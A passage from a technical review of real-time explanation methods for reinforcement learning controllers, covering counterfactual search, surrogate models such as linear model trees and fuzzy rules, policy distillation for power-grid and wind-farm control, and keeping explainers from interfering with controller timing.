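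Twenty steps cover one hour of insulin treatment, but a dose keeps acting after that hour ends. An alternative that improves this hour could therefore make the next one worse, as coasting first does for the braking vehicle.

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*, model each transition as $s_{t+1}=g(s_t,a_t,u_t)$, where $u_t$ stands for chance. They infer $u_t$ from the recording and reuse it for the alternative actions, so that luck stays fixed. Suppose the controller commanded 1.6 m/s² but the vehicle slowed at only 1.5 because of a slight slope. On the same slope, a command of 1.0 would have slowed it at 0.9. This works only if the model correctly separates chance from the effect of the action. Two models can fit the same recordings perfectly and still give different counterfactuals, so the researchers restrict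 their experiments to a class of models for which this cannot happen.

One paper allows at most $k$ changed actions and proves that finding the best sequence is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Its search explores the most promising sequences first and still guarantees the best answer under the model. For twelve decisions with three changes allowed, the search took about as much work as checking 7,400 of the more than 3 million possible sequences. On hospital records of patients with sepsis, the median improvement was 5 per cent. But the method chooses among 25 discrete treatments and needs the complete record, so it suits a review after the event better than a live display.

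### From milliseconds to minutes

Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs*, showed early on that a search over inputs can be fast. They used a linear model tree, which divides the states into regions and approximates the policy in each region with a linear formula. The explainer starts from the region that contains the current state and ranks the others by how close they are in the tree. It then solves a small optimisation problem inside each nearby region. If the user asks for a particular action $Y$, the stated aim is to minimise

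$$|x-x'|+(Y-y')^2+\|x-x'\|_0$$

where $x'$ is the alternative input, $y'$ is the tree's output for it, and the last term counts the inputs that change. (The published formula has minus signs in front of the last two terms, which would reward the opposite.) Finally, the explainer runs the real policy on $x'$ and reports the action it returns.

On a laptop processor, this took an average of 0.036 s for a vessel docking in a harbour, with eight inputs and three thrusters, and 0.21 s for balancing a pendulum. Ranking the regions took most of the time. The braking vehicle travels about 1.6 m in 0.21 s, so a supervisor could still use the answer.

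Because the real policy supplies the action, the explanation is always true of the policy. It may not be the nearest counterfactual, and the action may differ from the one requested where the tree is inaccurate. Two neighbouring states can also be far apart in the tree. If the first split is at a speed of 7.9 m/s, the explainer ranks every region below that speed last for a vehicle travelling at 8 m/s.

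Gjærum and colleagues also ran into impossible states. An explanation with a single change is the easiest to read, but the free end of a pendulum moves on a circle, so changing only its horizontal coordinate almost always gives an impossible position. Describing the pendulum by its angle solved the problem. They expect the problem to be much harder to solve for the docking vessel, whose inputs depend on one another in more complicated ways.

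Remman and Lekkas faced a larger version of this problem. Their small wheeled robot uses a laser scanner to measure the distance to the nearest object in 180 directions. Neighbouring readings usually come from the same object, so when an existing method changed the readings individually, the result looked like noise. Instead, they used a genetic algorithm to place virtual circles and rectangles around the robot, computed what the scanner would measure, and ran the policy on those readings. A genetic algorithm keeps the best candidates from each round and recombines and alters them for the next.

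With the robot in an empty room, Remman and Lekkas asked what would make it reverse. The calculation took 205.5 s, and the four answers they show all put an obstacle directly in front of the robot. When they placed a cardboard box there, the robot reversed. They then tried to trick the robot into crashing by asking what would make it drive towards a large box. After 39.8 s, one answer suggested another obstacle near the first. With a second box in place, the robot drove forward as predicted, but then manoeuvred back and forth and went around both boxes. They acknowledge that an answer about one step may not predict what the agent does afterwards. In both tests they gave similarity to the original readings a weight of zero, so the search looked for any arrangement that worked rather than the smallest change.

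*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) introduces EARL, a software library of counterfactual methods, and compares the methods on one task, a simulated bike-sharing scheme. The controller reads 38 values and decides which of five stations to move bikes between and how many to move. For each of 100 selected states, the library searched for a similar state in which the controller would act differently.

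| Method | Preparation | Time per explanation | Plausible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search over future actions (RACCER) | none | 191.2 s | 100% |
| Evolutionary search over future actions | none | 34.8 s | 100% |
| Evolutionary search over past actions | none | 70.7 s | 100% |
| Trained generator | about 16 hours | under 0.001 s | 82% |

Even the fastest search would finish half a minute after the braking vehicle had stopped. That delay may be acceptable for the bike scheme, but Gajcin and colleagues consider scalability the main weakness of the searches. The test was also fairly easy because any change of action counted, even moving nine bikes instead of ten.

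All three searches need a simulator that the explainer can reset to a chosen state, a function the researchers had to add to the bike simulator. An operator who has only the trained policy would first have to build a model of the environment, and errors in that model would carry over into the explanations.

### Answers that jump between neighbouring states

On a live display, consecutive answers should resemble one another. Suppose the explainer may change only one input of the braking rule, and a change of 7 m counts as much as a change of 1 m/s. A tenth of a second into the stop, the optimal answer is that the vehicle would brake at 1.0 if it were travelling at 6.2 m/s. A tenth of a second later, the optimal answer is that it would brake at 1.0 if the line were 29.5 m away. The vehicle has moved less than a metre and its braking has not changed. The answer switches because, on this scale,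 the required change in distance has just become smaller than the required change in speed.

*Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* gives this behaviour a measure, called local instability. The 2021 paper defines it as the average distance between the counterfactual for an input $x$ and the counterfactual for a slightly altered input $z$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\,d(\mathrm{CF}(x),\mathrm{CF}(z))\,\big]$$

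Neural networks add a second source of jumps. Many methods improve a candidate step by step until no small change helps. With a complicated network, the search can stop at a local minimum, which is better than nearby candidates but not the best overall. *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (2023) describes how a slight change to the input can send the search to a different minimum, and how a randomised search can return different answers for the same input. As with LIME's random samples, a supervisor could mistake these differences for a change in the controller.

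Searching for an altered policy has the same weakness. Rachum and colleagues discuss COUNTERPOL, which looks for the smallest change to a policy that would bring its performance to a chosen level. If several changes are equally small, the one it finds can depend on where the search begins.

The survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024) describes methods that return a set of counterfactuals and guarantee, under certain assumptions, that the sets for similar inputs contain similar members. For the braking rule, a display could always show both the speed and the distance that would lead to 1.0. The numbers would then change smoothly, but the supervisor would have twice as much to read.

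### Replacing the search with a trained generator

The usual remedy for slow optimisation is to train a network to produce counterfactuals directly. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026) does this for time-series classifiers. A generator proposes a changed series, receives a reward if the classification flips and the change is small, and improves by trial and error. Once trained, it needs no separate optimisation for each series. The same approach can work for a controller, as with EARL's generator, which produces answers in under a millisecond.

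Training EARL's generator for sixteen hours takes as long as about 1,650 runs of EARL's fastest search. At one question a minute, the generator would recover that time in a little over a day, so the training time is acceptable for a busy display. The quality of its answers is a bigger concern. On average, the generator changed 69 per cent of the 38 inputs, compared with 31 per cent for the tree search, and 18 per cent of its answers broke basic rules, such as the limit on how many bikes a station can hold.

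A generated state may also fail to produce the requested action. In the earlier tests of RACCER, Gajcin and Dusparic compared it with GANterfactual-RL, the generator that EARL later adapted. GANterfactual-RL returned a state for every request, but the policy chose the requested action in only 58 per cent of those states in one game and 46 per cent in the other. In the second game, the figure fell to 20 per cent for a policy that had received a tenth of the training. The generator was designed for images, so it probably performed below its best in these games. Still, people who saw RACCER's answers then predicted the agent's actions correctly 76 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for those who saw the generator's.

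Checking a generated state takes a single pass through the policy, as in the method of Gjærum and colleagues. An explainer can therefore discard wrong answers, but it then has nothing to show unless it runs a slow search instead. The check does not show whether a smaller change would have been enough, or whether the state is possible.

If the supplier updates the policy, the generator needs retraining, and advice based on its earlier answers may no longer hold. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) notes that retraining a model on the same data with different settings raises this problem too.

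Changes in the environment are harder to notice. With the worn brakes from the forecasting example, a vehicle that commanded 1.0 m/s² from 32 m would reach 20 m at 6.51 m/s instead of 6.32 m/s, and the rule would then command 1.06 m/s². A generator trained with unworn brakes would still recommend the old sequence. Running the policy on the predicted state would not reveal the error, because the rule still outputs 1.0 m/s² at 20 m and 6.32 m/s.

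## Approximating the policy with a simpler model

The linear model tree that sped up the search for counterfactuals can also serve as a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the policy and that people read in its place. Like the trained generator, a surrogate needs most of its computation before the controller starts. The same fitted surrogate can then give attributions, rules or counterfactuals.

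### Fitting a surrogate

An engineer runs the policy on a collection of states, records the action for each one, and fits a readable model, called a surrogate, to these pairs. At run time, the explainer evaluates the surrogate on the current state. This doesn't require the reward function or the network's internals, so an operator who bought a finished controller can do it. Gjærum (2023), in a doctoral thesis on explaining robots in real time, warns that the explanations are valid only to the extent that the surrogate resembles the policy.

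That similarity depends on which states the engineer collects. Suppose they all come from the log of one stop in the running example. The rule brakes at 1.6 m/s² throughout, so a model that always outputs −1.6 m/s² fits the log perfectly, even though it uses neither speed nor distance. The data therefore have to include states off the usual path.

A linear formula is the simplest surrogate that uses both inputs. Close to 20 m and 8 m/s, it has the slopes that LIME finds in a very narrow neighbourhood, and the constant happens to be zero:

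$$\hat a = 0.08\,d - 0.4\,v$$

| State | Policy | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m, 8 m/s | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| 18 m, 8 m/s | −1.78 | −1.76 |
| 10 m, 8 m/s | −3.2 | −2.4 |
| 40 m, 4 m/s | −0.2 | +1.6 |

Two metres from the point where the formula was fitted, it still matches the policy well. At 10 m from the line, it gives a quarter less braking than the policy, because halving the distance doubles the braking needed, while the formula's output changes by a constant 0.08 per metre. At 40 m and 4 m/s, it would give acceleration towards the line. LIME avoids this problem by fitting a new formula for every decision, but a surrogate for the whole policy needs several formulas and a way to choose between them.

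### Linear model trees and a docking vessel

A linear model tree divides the inputs into regions, or leaves, using yes-or-no tests on single inputs, and has one linear formula for each leaf. For the braking rule, a tree with one test could use the formula above when $d$ is more than 10 m and $0.32\,d-0.8\,v$ otherwise. The second formula is exact at 5 m and 4 m/s, and it gives the correct −3.2 at 10 m and 8 m/s.

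In *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022) fitted a tree to a neural network that docks a vessel in a simulation of Trondheim harbour. The network's nine inputs describe the vessel's position and heading relative to its berth, its velocities, the nearest obstacle and whether the vessel has hit anything. Its five outputs are the force and angle of each of two rotating thrusters at the back and the force of a sideways thruster at the front.

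The fitting algorithm starts with all the recorded states in one region. It tries a grid of thresholds on every input, fits a least-squares formula on each side of each threshold, and keeps the split with the smallest total error:

$$\min_{\text{input},\,t}\;\big[\,L(\mathcal{D}_{\le t})+L(\mathcal{D}_{>t})\,\big]$$

Here $L$ is the squared error of the formula fitted to the states on one side of the threshold $t$. The algorithm then splits the most promising region and repeats until the tree reaches a maximum number of leaves. Capping the leaves instead of the depth lets the tree grow deep where the network manoeuvres in complicated ways and stay shallow in open water. The search is greedy, so it can miss a good split that only becomes available after a poor one. Small random shifts in the thresholds produce a different tree on each run, and the engineer can keep the best.

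The researchers fitted one tree with five formulas in each leaf, rather than a separate tree for each of the five outputs. The single tree was simpler and much faster to build. They scaled the outputs to a common range and averaged the errors across outputs when judging a split.

The first trees were very sensitive to the data. To improve them, the researchers let each tree steer the vessel, collected more states from the runs that failed, and built a new tree. They did this ten times. The best tree had 681 leaves, and its mean errors were 8 to 9 per cent of each output's range. When it steered the vessel, it crashed about 3 per cent more often than the network.

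In *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022) later used knowledge of the task to make the tree split first on position and heading, then on the nearest obstacle, and then on the velocities. This removed the need for repeated rounds of data collection and cut the time to build a 50-leaf tree from 171 s to 118 s.

| Tree | Leaves | Mean error, as a share of each output's range |
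|---|---|---|
| Any input at any split | 467 | 3.8–7.8% |
| Ordered inputs | 100 | 1.8–2.7% |
| Ordered inputs | 312 | 1.3–2.2% |

The standard deviations of the errors for the largest ordered tree were 3.5 to 4.6 per cent of the range, at least about twice the mean errors, so some individual errors must have been much larger than average. The output errors are hard to interpret one at a time, because an error in a thruster's angle is harmless if the thruster produces no force. Small errors in several outputs can also add up to a different total force. Gjærum and colleagues therefore also compared the total forces and turning moment, and found them very similar but not identical.

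Neither docking study reports how long an explanation takes, but running the tree alongside the network should add almost nothing to the computing load. The 312-leaf tree makes at most 12 comparisons and then evaluates five formulas with eight inputs each, which takes about 40 multiplications. The network has two layers of 400 units and needs about 165,000 multiplications.

Reading the tree is harder. It contains 1,560 formulas, and the researchers concede that nobody could grasp it as a whole, although a person can follow any single path. For a live explanation they use only the formula in the current leaf, and give each input the share

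$$I_i=\frac{w_i x_i}{\sum_j |w_j x_j|}$$

where $x_i$ is the input's value and $w_i$ its coefficient. For the braking formula at 20 m and 8 m/s, the products are +1.6 for distance and −3.2 for speed. Distance gets a share of +33 per cent, as a reason to brake less, and speed gets −67 per cent.

These shares depend on where each variable's zero is set. If the vehicle's position is recorded as metres travelled past a marker 40 m before the line, the same formula becomes $3.2-0.08\,x-0.4\,v$. Position's share is now −33 per cent, which makes it a reason to brake more, because the calculation leaves out the constant 3.2. For the docking vessel, zero is a natural reference for position, since it marks the berth, but not for distance to the nearest obstacle, where it means a collision.

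The shares also jump when the vehicle moves from one leaf to the next. In the two-leaf braking tree, the share for distance goes from 26 to 41 per cent as the vehicle passes 10 m, although the policy's braking has not changed. Both docking studies report such jumps. They also note that the shares do not reflect the questions that led to the leaf, and that a leaf with a constant output gives no attributions.

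### Slanted splits, blended rules and soft trees

A decision tree that tests one input at a time produces boundaries shaped like staircases. For the braking rule, the states that require braking at 1.6 m/s² lie on a curve. Between 10 and 30 m from the line, the boundary of the single condition $v>4+0.2\,d$ stays within 0.35 m/s of that curve. A tree that tests speed and distance separately would need about six steps to follow the curve as closely.

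*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) uses slanted conditions of this kind, called oblique splits, for controllers with continuous actions. It records the policy's runs and groups similar states so that frequently visited regions do not dominate. It then adds noise to the group centres and runs the policy on the resulting states. A tree with oblique splits divides these states into regions and fits a linear formula for each action in every region. Finally, it drops inputs that hardly affect the fit and merges neighbouring regions if one formula serves both. On Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, two rules matched the original policy's performance.

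They tested the method on nine simulated control tasks. Its surrogates earned at least as much reward as ordinary decision trees and RuleFit, an older rule-learning method. Cubist, which also combines rules with linear formulas, was the closest competitor. It did slightly better on the running task HalfCheetah, within the margin of error, but its models were consistently larger. Fitting and testing took about 20 s for Mountain Car and 30 minutes for HalfCheetah, compared with 5 s and 15 s for ordinary trees.

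A small model can still be hard to read. For a simulated swimmer, the condition that separates two regions uses a weighted sum of five angles and speeds, and one of the torque formulas has six such terms and a constant. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had six large language models rate how understandable the rules were, and the models rated ORCAID above the alternatives in most tasks. They leave testing with people to future work.

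The rules helped to find faults in the original policies. A swimmer's left and right are symmetrical, so a good policy should handle mirrored states in the same way. The researchers mirrored some of the rules and let them overrule the policy in the states they covered. This raised the swimmer's return by up to 4.2 per cent, which suggests that the policy had not fully learned the symmetry.

Fuzzy rules deal with the jumps between leaves. In a fuzzy surrogate, a condition such as "the line is near" can be partly true, and the output is an average of all the rules' formulas, weighted by how far each rule applies:

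$$\hat a(s)=\sum_n \omega_n(s)\,f_n(s)$$

The weights $\omega_n$ add up to 1. With one rule for "near" and another for "far", the braking surrogate would move gradually from one formula to the other instead of switching at 10 m. But if every combination of conditions needs its own rule, the number of rules grows quickly. With three levels per input, two inputs need 9 rules and five inputs need 243.

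*Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (Yin, Lam and Watson, 2026) fitted such rules to a reinforcement learning policy that steers a small wheeled robot around obstacles, with a separate surrogate around each of 100 states in four layouts. The fuzzy surrogates accounted for 74 to 80 per cent of the variation in the robot's turning, compared with 24 to 29 per cent for LIME's linear surrogates. Importance scores read from the fuzzy rules also matched the measured effects of removing inputs better than SHAP's scores did, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.67 against 0.54 to 0.59.

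However, they explained the absolute difference between the two wheel speeds. This measures how sharply the robot turns but not in which direction, so a supervisor could not learn from it why the robot went left. They also used five summary measures as inputs, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, instead of the 14 numbers that the policy reads. The full procedure for fitting one local surrogate takes about 2,550 rounds of adjustment, so it looks better suited to use in advance than between two control steps.

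Soft decision trees combine a tree with small neural units. In 2022, Guo, Zhou and Wei, in *Exploring online and offline explainability in deep reinforcement learning*, used one to explain a controller that keeps aircraft apart by telling each to slow down, hold its speed or accelerate. Each branching point $k$ computes a weighted sum of all the inputs and turns it into a probability of going left:

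$$p_k(s)=\sigma(\beta\, w_k\cdot s)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, $w_k$ holds the weights, and $\beta$ sets how sharp the choice is. Each leaf holds probabilities for the three actions. The tree runs beside the controller and needs one pass per decision. Since the controller decides only every 12 s, there is also time to read the result. The display highlights the input with the largest weight at each branching point on the path. This is a rough guide, because an input with a large weight contributes little when its value is close to zero.

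The researchers tested two controllers on two airspace layouts. Trees with six levels and normalised inputs chose the same action as the controller in 78 to 98 per cent of states, compared with 71 to 92 per cent for ordinary trees of the same depth. The score was 88 per cent for one pairing of controller and layout, which had 27 aircraft in a published snapshot. At that rate, the tree would explain an action that the controller did not choose for about three of those aircraft in every round.

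A soft tree is readable when it uses only its most probable leaf, but with continuous actions this can lose much of its accuracy. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2026) found that a three-level soft tree accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in a controller's actions when it averaged over all its leaves, but only 27 per cent when it used the most probable one. An ordinary tree accounted for 45 per cent.

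### Beside the controller or in its place

The surrogate trees for the docking vessel and the aircraft explain a network that still controls the vehicle, so an error in the tree produces a wrong explanation but does not affect how the vehicle moves. The explainer can also compare the surrogate's action with the controller's at every step and withhold the explanation if they differ too much. This check takes almost no extra computation because the controller has already computed its action.

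Disagreement between the tree and the network may be informative. In the first docking study, the two differed most in situations where the network failed, and Gjærum and colleagues suggest using large differences to alert an overseer. They add that the tree may have had too little data in those situations, so an alert would not show which model is wrong.

A surrogate can choose the same actions as the policy for different reasons. The constant surrogate matches the braking rule at every step of an undisturbed stop, and only a test with altered inputs would reveal the difference between them.

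The other option is to remove the network and let the surrogate control the vessel. The explanation is then exact because the displayed formula sets the thrusters, as in policies that engineers design to be readable from the start. Both Gjærum's group and Lopez-Miguel's consider this an attractive use for an accurate enough surrogate. But the surrogate is a different controller, so it needs its own safety tests, and its rules explain its own actions, not those of the network it replaced. Replacing the network also necessarily violates the non-interference requirement.

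### Small errors once the surrogate acts

Imitation accuracy guarantees less when the surrogate replaces the policy, because the surrogate's actions then determine which states it reaches next. Suppose one surrogate for the braking rule always brakes 5 per cent less than the rule would in the current state, and another always brakes at 1.52 m/s². Both are wrong by exactly 0.08 m/s² at every step of the recorded stop, so no measure of imitation error on that log can distinguish them.

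When the first surrogate controls the vehicle, it makes up for its gentle start by braking harder later, as the rule does with worn brakes, and the vehicle stops within a few millimetres of the line. The constant surrogate never brakes harder. After 2.5 s, the vehicle is 4.75 m from the line and moving at 4.2 m/s, where the rule would brake at 1.86 m/s². The imitation error has grown from 0.08 to 0.34 m/s², and the vehicle stops about a metre past the line.

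Errors compound because a small error leads to a slightly unfamiliar state, where the surrogate is less accurate, and the next error leads further from the data. The linear fit from the start of this section shows the same effect. It starts with no error at 20 m and 8 m/s, but if it controls the vehicle, the vehicle crosses the line at about 2.6 m/s and stops 4 m beyond it. Adding the second leaf roughly halves the crossing speed.

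Yin and colleagues measured the difference between the two kinds of accuracy on a simulated cart that balances a pole. The controller was designed by hand rather than trained by reinforcement learning, but the problem is the same. They compared surrogates by their error in the force on the cart in states near a chosen starting point, and by how far the pole's angle strayed from its original course when the surrogate controlled the cart.

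| Data used for fitting | Error in force | Error in the pole's angle |
|---|---|---|
| States from the whole range | 102.6 | 0.0228 |
| Nearby states only | 5.0 | 0.0247 |
| Nearby states, then the whole range added | 8.2 | 0.0034 |
| The same, then the resulting motion added | 2.5 | 0.0012 |

Fitting the surrogate to nearby states made its force about twenty times more accurate but did not improve the motion, probably because the pole soon moved outside that region. Adding states from the whole range made the nearby forces less accurate but the motion much better. The last step simulates the motion under both controllers and adjusts the surrogate to reduce the difference, so it requires a model of the system.

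ORCAID uses a general remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The surrogate drives in the simulator, and the method runs the original policy on the states the surrogate reaches. It adds the states where the two actions differ strongly to the training data, refits the surrogate, and repeats until the reward stops improving. For the constant braking surrogate, the new data would include the state at 4.75 m and 4.2 m/s with the correct action of −1.86, so the refitted surrogate would have to take speed and distance into account. An operator who has only the trained policy can supply the correct actions but needs a simulator to find out which states the surrogate would reach. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues found that even with DAgger, a lower imitation error did not always mean better control.

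### Replacing a power-grid controller and a wind-farm controller

A simpler model can even outperform the controller it replaces. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a neural network to switch connections in a simulated grid with 14 substations to relieve overloaded lines. The network chooses one of 219 actions every five minutes. They then fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves to the network's actions in stressed states, where at least one line carried more than 85 per cent of its limit. Fitting a simpler model to a trained network's actions is called policy distillation.

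The tree matched the network's preferred action in 78.3 per cent of test states, and its choice was among the network's top three in 99.9 per cent. The second figure is less impressive because two actions dominated the data and one leaf, covering about 90 per cent of the samples, always recommends the same action. In 100 test runs of up to three weeks of simulated time, the tree kept the grid working for 21.7 per cent longer on average than the network. It completed 59 runs, compared with 37 for the network and 3 for doing nothing.

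Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest several reasons why the tree outperformed the network. The network had not finished learning and chose its actions partly at random, while the tree always makes the same choice in the same state. The tree's training data also concentrated on the states where decisions matter. If the randomness is the main reason, the network could have narrowed the gap by always taking its preferred action.

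They describe the tree as needing much less computation than the network, but their timings do not show this. Averaged over all steps, the tree took about 3.0 ms a step and the network 3.1 ms. A policy that does nothing took 3.8 ms, so the simulator must account for most of the time. The tree needs at most 18 comparisons per decision, and timing both models without the simulator would probably confirm that the tree is faster.

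The tree also bases its decisions on different information. The network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, whereas the tree relied mainly on how the substations were connected. An engineer who read the tree to understand the network would therefore be misled, despite the high agreement between them. If the tree is used as the controller, its rules correctly explain its own decisions, but they may fail when the same connections occur under different electrical loads. In one run that it completed, the tree briefly pushed a line above 120 per cent of its limit.

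In the wind-farm study, Bruninx and colleagues replaced a controller with continuous actions. Each minute, it sets how far a 370 MW offshore wind farm should depart from its traded schedule. The owner pays or earns money according to whether the departure helps to balance the grid. Their surrogate is an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate functions of one or two inputs:

$$\hat a=\beta_0+\sum_i f_i(z_i)+\sum_{i,j} f_{i,j}(z_i,z_j)$$

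where $z_i$ are the inputs and $\beta_0$ is a constant. People can view each function as a curve or a heat map, and the terms add up exactly to the action. In one example, the model reduces the farm's output by 35.2 MW, and a chart breaks this figure down into seven terms. The largest comes from a strongly negative electricity price.

The researchers tested the controllers in a simulation built from six months of real grid and wind data.

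| Controller | Variation in the original's actions accounted for | Reduction in imbalance costs |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | – | 93% |
| Boosting machine, all terms | 61% | 89% |
| Boosting machine, terms chosen with experts | 57% | 80% |
| Same, with profitable decisions weighted more | 57% | 82% |
| Decision tree with three levels | 45% | 77% |
| Fixed price thresholds | – | 54% |

The boosting machine missed much of the variation in the network's actions but kept most of the savings. Weighting the profitable decisions lowered the remaining costs by about 8 per cent and left the imitation score unchanged, so the two measures again did not move together. Bruninx and colleagues do not report execution times, but speed is unlikely to be a problem because the model has a minute to look up seven terms.

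The version chosen with experts departs from the network on purpose. The full model tended to keep pushing output in whichever direction it had already deviated from the schedule. That made sense when the farm was deliberately holding back power, but the deviation could also come from a wrong wind forecast. The farm would then have followed the forecast error regardless of what the grid needed. The researchers replaced the term behind this behavior with one that responds only when the farm is holding back power. The resulting controller is easier to justify to the grid operator but is a less faithful account of the network.

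## Keeping explanations current without changing the controller

The readable model in the wind-farm study became a new controller, with its own decisions to test. An operator who keeps the original network has to run an explainer beside it, perhaps for years, while the traffic, the equipment and the staff change. The operator has to keep the explainer current without altering the controller's actions or their timing.

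### What non-interference requires

Let $h_t$ be everything the controller has observed and done up to step $t$, let $a_t$ be its next action, and let $\tau_t$ be the delay before that action takes effect. An explainer does not interfere if, for every possible history,

$$P_{\text{on}}(a_t,\tau_t\mid h_t)=P_{\text{off}}(a_t,\tau_t\mid h_t)$$

where "on" and "off" refer to the explainer. The condition compares probabilities because some policies choose partly at random, and because computing times vary a little even without an explainer. For the braking rule it is stricter. At 20 m and 8 m/s, the rule must output 1.6 m/s² either way, and just as promptly.

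An explainer can change a controller's behavior without changing the network's weights. Some policies keep a memory that updates on every pass, so probing them with an altered input would corrupt the memory used for the next real decision. Others rescale their inputs using running averages, which probes would shift. Running the probes on a separate copy of the policy avoids both problems.

To check that an explainer does not affect the controller, an engineer has to replay the same inputs with and without it and compare the actions and their timing, because a single log covers only one of the two cases. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) describes a test of this kind on an unmanned aircraft. The researchers compared how often each component produced data with and without a monitor, a program that checks flight data against rules. The monitor was fast enough for normal use, but a simulated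 burst of data slightly disturbed the timing. They compared average frequencies, which can hide a rare late decision. In a loop that runs ten times a second, one decision could arrive 50 ms late and the next on schedule without changing the average.

### Sharing a processor

*A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) uses the term "probe effect" for cases in which observing a system changes its behaviour, including its timing. This is likely when the controller and the explainer share a processor. A controller that decides ten times a second, with each pass taking 67 ms, uses 670 ms of every second. That leaves the explainer time for four passes a second, so a hundred probes would take more than 20 s. A single probe could also delay a decision by up to 67 ms if the processor cannot interrupt it.

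Running both programs at once slows them both. *ML Inference Scheduling with Predictable Latency* (2025) simulated neural networks sharing a graphics processor (GPU). With at most two batches running together, computations took up to 1.52 times their usual time at the 95th percentile.

Sharma, Qiu and Srivastava (2026), in *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears*, give a formula for what such a delay costs in emergency braking. A vehicle at speed $v$ that brakes at $b$ after a computing delay $\tau$ needs a distance of

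$$v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

Suppose an obstacle appears 4.7 m ahead of a vehicle travelling at 8 m/s, and the brakes can deliver 8 m/s². With a 67 ms delay before braking, the vehicle stops 16 cm short of the obstacle. If an explainer increases the delay by the same factor of 1.52, to 102 ms, the vehicle hits it at 1.4 m/s.

Giving each program a fixed share of the GPU does not fully solve the problem. *PairSight* (2026) reports that one network's computing time varied with the program running beside it, even when its share stayed the same. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) addresses delays from the central processor, which normally starts each round of GPU work and also runs background programs. Moving the whole repeating loop onto the GPU reduced the variation in total delay from 4.83 ms to 0.66 ms in a system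 that sends camera images to a display 60 times a second. An explainer could then use the central processor with little effect on the loop, but one that needed the GPU would still compete with the controller.

The safer arrangement is a separate computer that reads data the system already produces. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) warns that just sending extra messages to a monitor can make a controller miss deadlines if its processor is almost fully loaded. The paper recommends listening to the existing data connection instead. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020) describes an autonomous German Aerospace Center aircraft whose logging component passes data to the monitor, so the flight controller sends nothing extra.

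### New conditions, a new policy or a new reader

An explanation can go out of date for different reasons, and each calls for a different repair.

| What changed | What remains valid | What the explainer must redo |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes wear or traffic grows | Direct probes of the policy | Forecasts and averages over recent states |
| The supplier updates the policy | Records of the surroundings | Surrogates, attribution networks and counts of past actions |
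| A different person takes over | The computed explanation | Its wording, detail and perhaps its baseline |

If the brakes wear, for example, a probe of the braking rule still returns the right answer, but a forecast has to account for the wear. After a policy update, the forecast's model of the vehicle is still valid, but old probe results may no longer be.

Many explainers keep up by updating a running average. After each new value $x$, they replace the average $m$ with

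$$(1-\alpha)\,m+\alpha x$$

A larger $\alpha$ discounts old data faster but makes the average noisier. With $\alpha=0.01$ in a loop that runs ten times a second, data from before the five-second stop still carries 61 per cent of the weight when the stop ends. With $\alpha=0.1$, it carries under 1 per cent, but a few unusual readings can move the average considerably.

*Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)* (2022) incrementally updates importance scores, which measure how much scrambling an input worsens a model's performance. In one test, the researchers swapped two important inputs with two unimportant ones after 10,000 samples. The scores quickly followed the change and stayed close to those from repeated full calculations. *iSAGE* (2023) does the same for a score based on Shapley values, and warns that methods that process all the data as one batch are likely to give wrong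 explanations when conditions drift. Both methods explain models that keep learning from examples with known answers. A controller receives no stream of correct actions, so an engineer would have to measure importance against the controller's own choices.

An explainer may also need to detect when individual attributions are out of date. *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams* (2022) shows that when a model keeps learning from drifting data, its attributions can change drastically. FastSVERL, the attribution network described earlier, can keep training as the policy changes.

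An explanation can be adapted to a different reader without any new computation about the policy. The docking study by Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues proposed one display for developers and another for seafarers, both based on the same linear model tree.

### SIA: running statistics instead of probes

Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, describe an explainer that updates itself by counting. They built it for mobile-network controllers that receive short-term forecasts as well as current measurements. They tested it on a controller that picks video quality, one that schedules users on a large antenna array, and one that divides radio capacity among three types of traffic.

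At every step, SIA turns each measurement into a symbol with up to three parts. Suppose throughput rises from 12.3 to 15.7 megabits per second. SIA labels this change "increasing" because it exceeds 5 per cent. The new value is at the 72nd percentile of past values, within the "high" band between the 60th and 80th. The forecast for the next four steps declines to 9.7 megabits per second, a steep drop compared with past changes, so SIA labels the trend "dropping". SIA updates the percentiles after each reading without storing every past reading.

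SIA then keeps a separate graph for each measurement. The nodes are symbols and the links are the controller's actions, with counts and average rewards attached. With three directions, five levels and three trends, each graph has at most 45 nodes. Seven measurements need at most 315 nodes, whereas a single graph of all their combinations could need about 370 billion.

The moving percentiles keep the labels meaningful as conditions change, but they can mix different situations. If the braking vehicle moves from town streets to a motorway, "high speed" might come to mean 30 m/s instead of 8 m/s. At 100 m from the line, the braking rule outputs 4.5 m/s² at 30 m/s and 0.32 m/s² at 8 m/s. SIA would give both situations the same label, although the policy has not changed.

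### How the Influence Score works

To explain a decision, SIA gives each measurement an Influence Score. It looks up the measurement's current symbol $s_k$ and computes how often the controller took each action when that symbol occurred:

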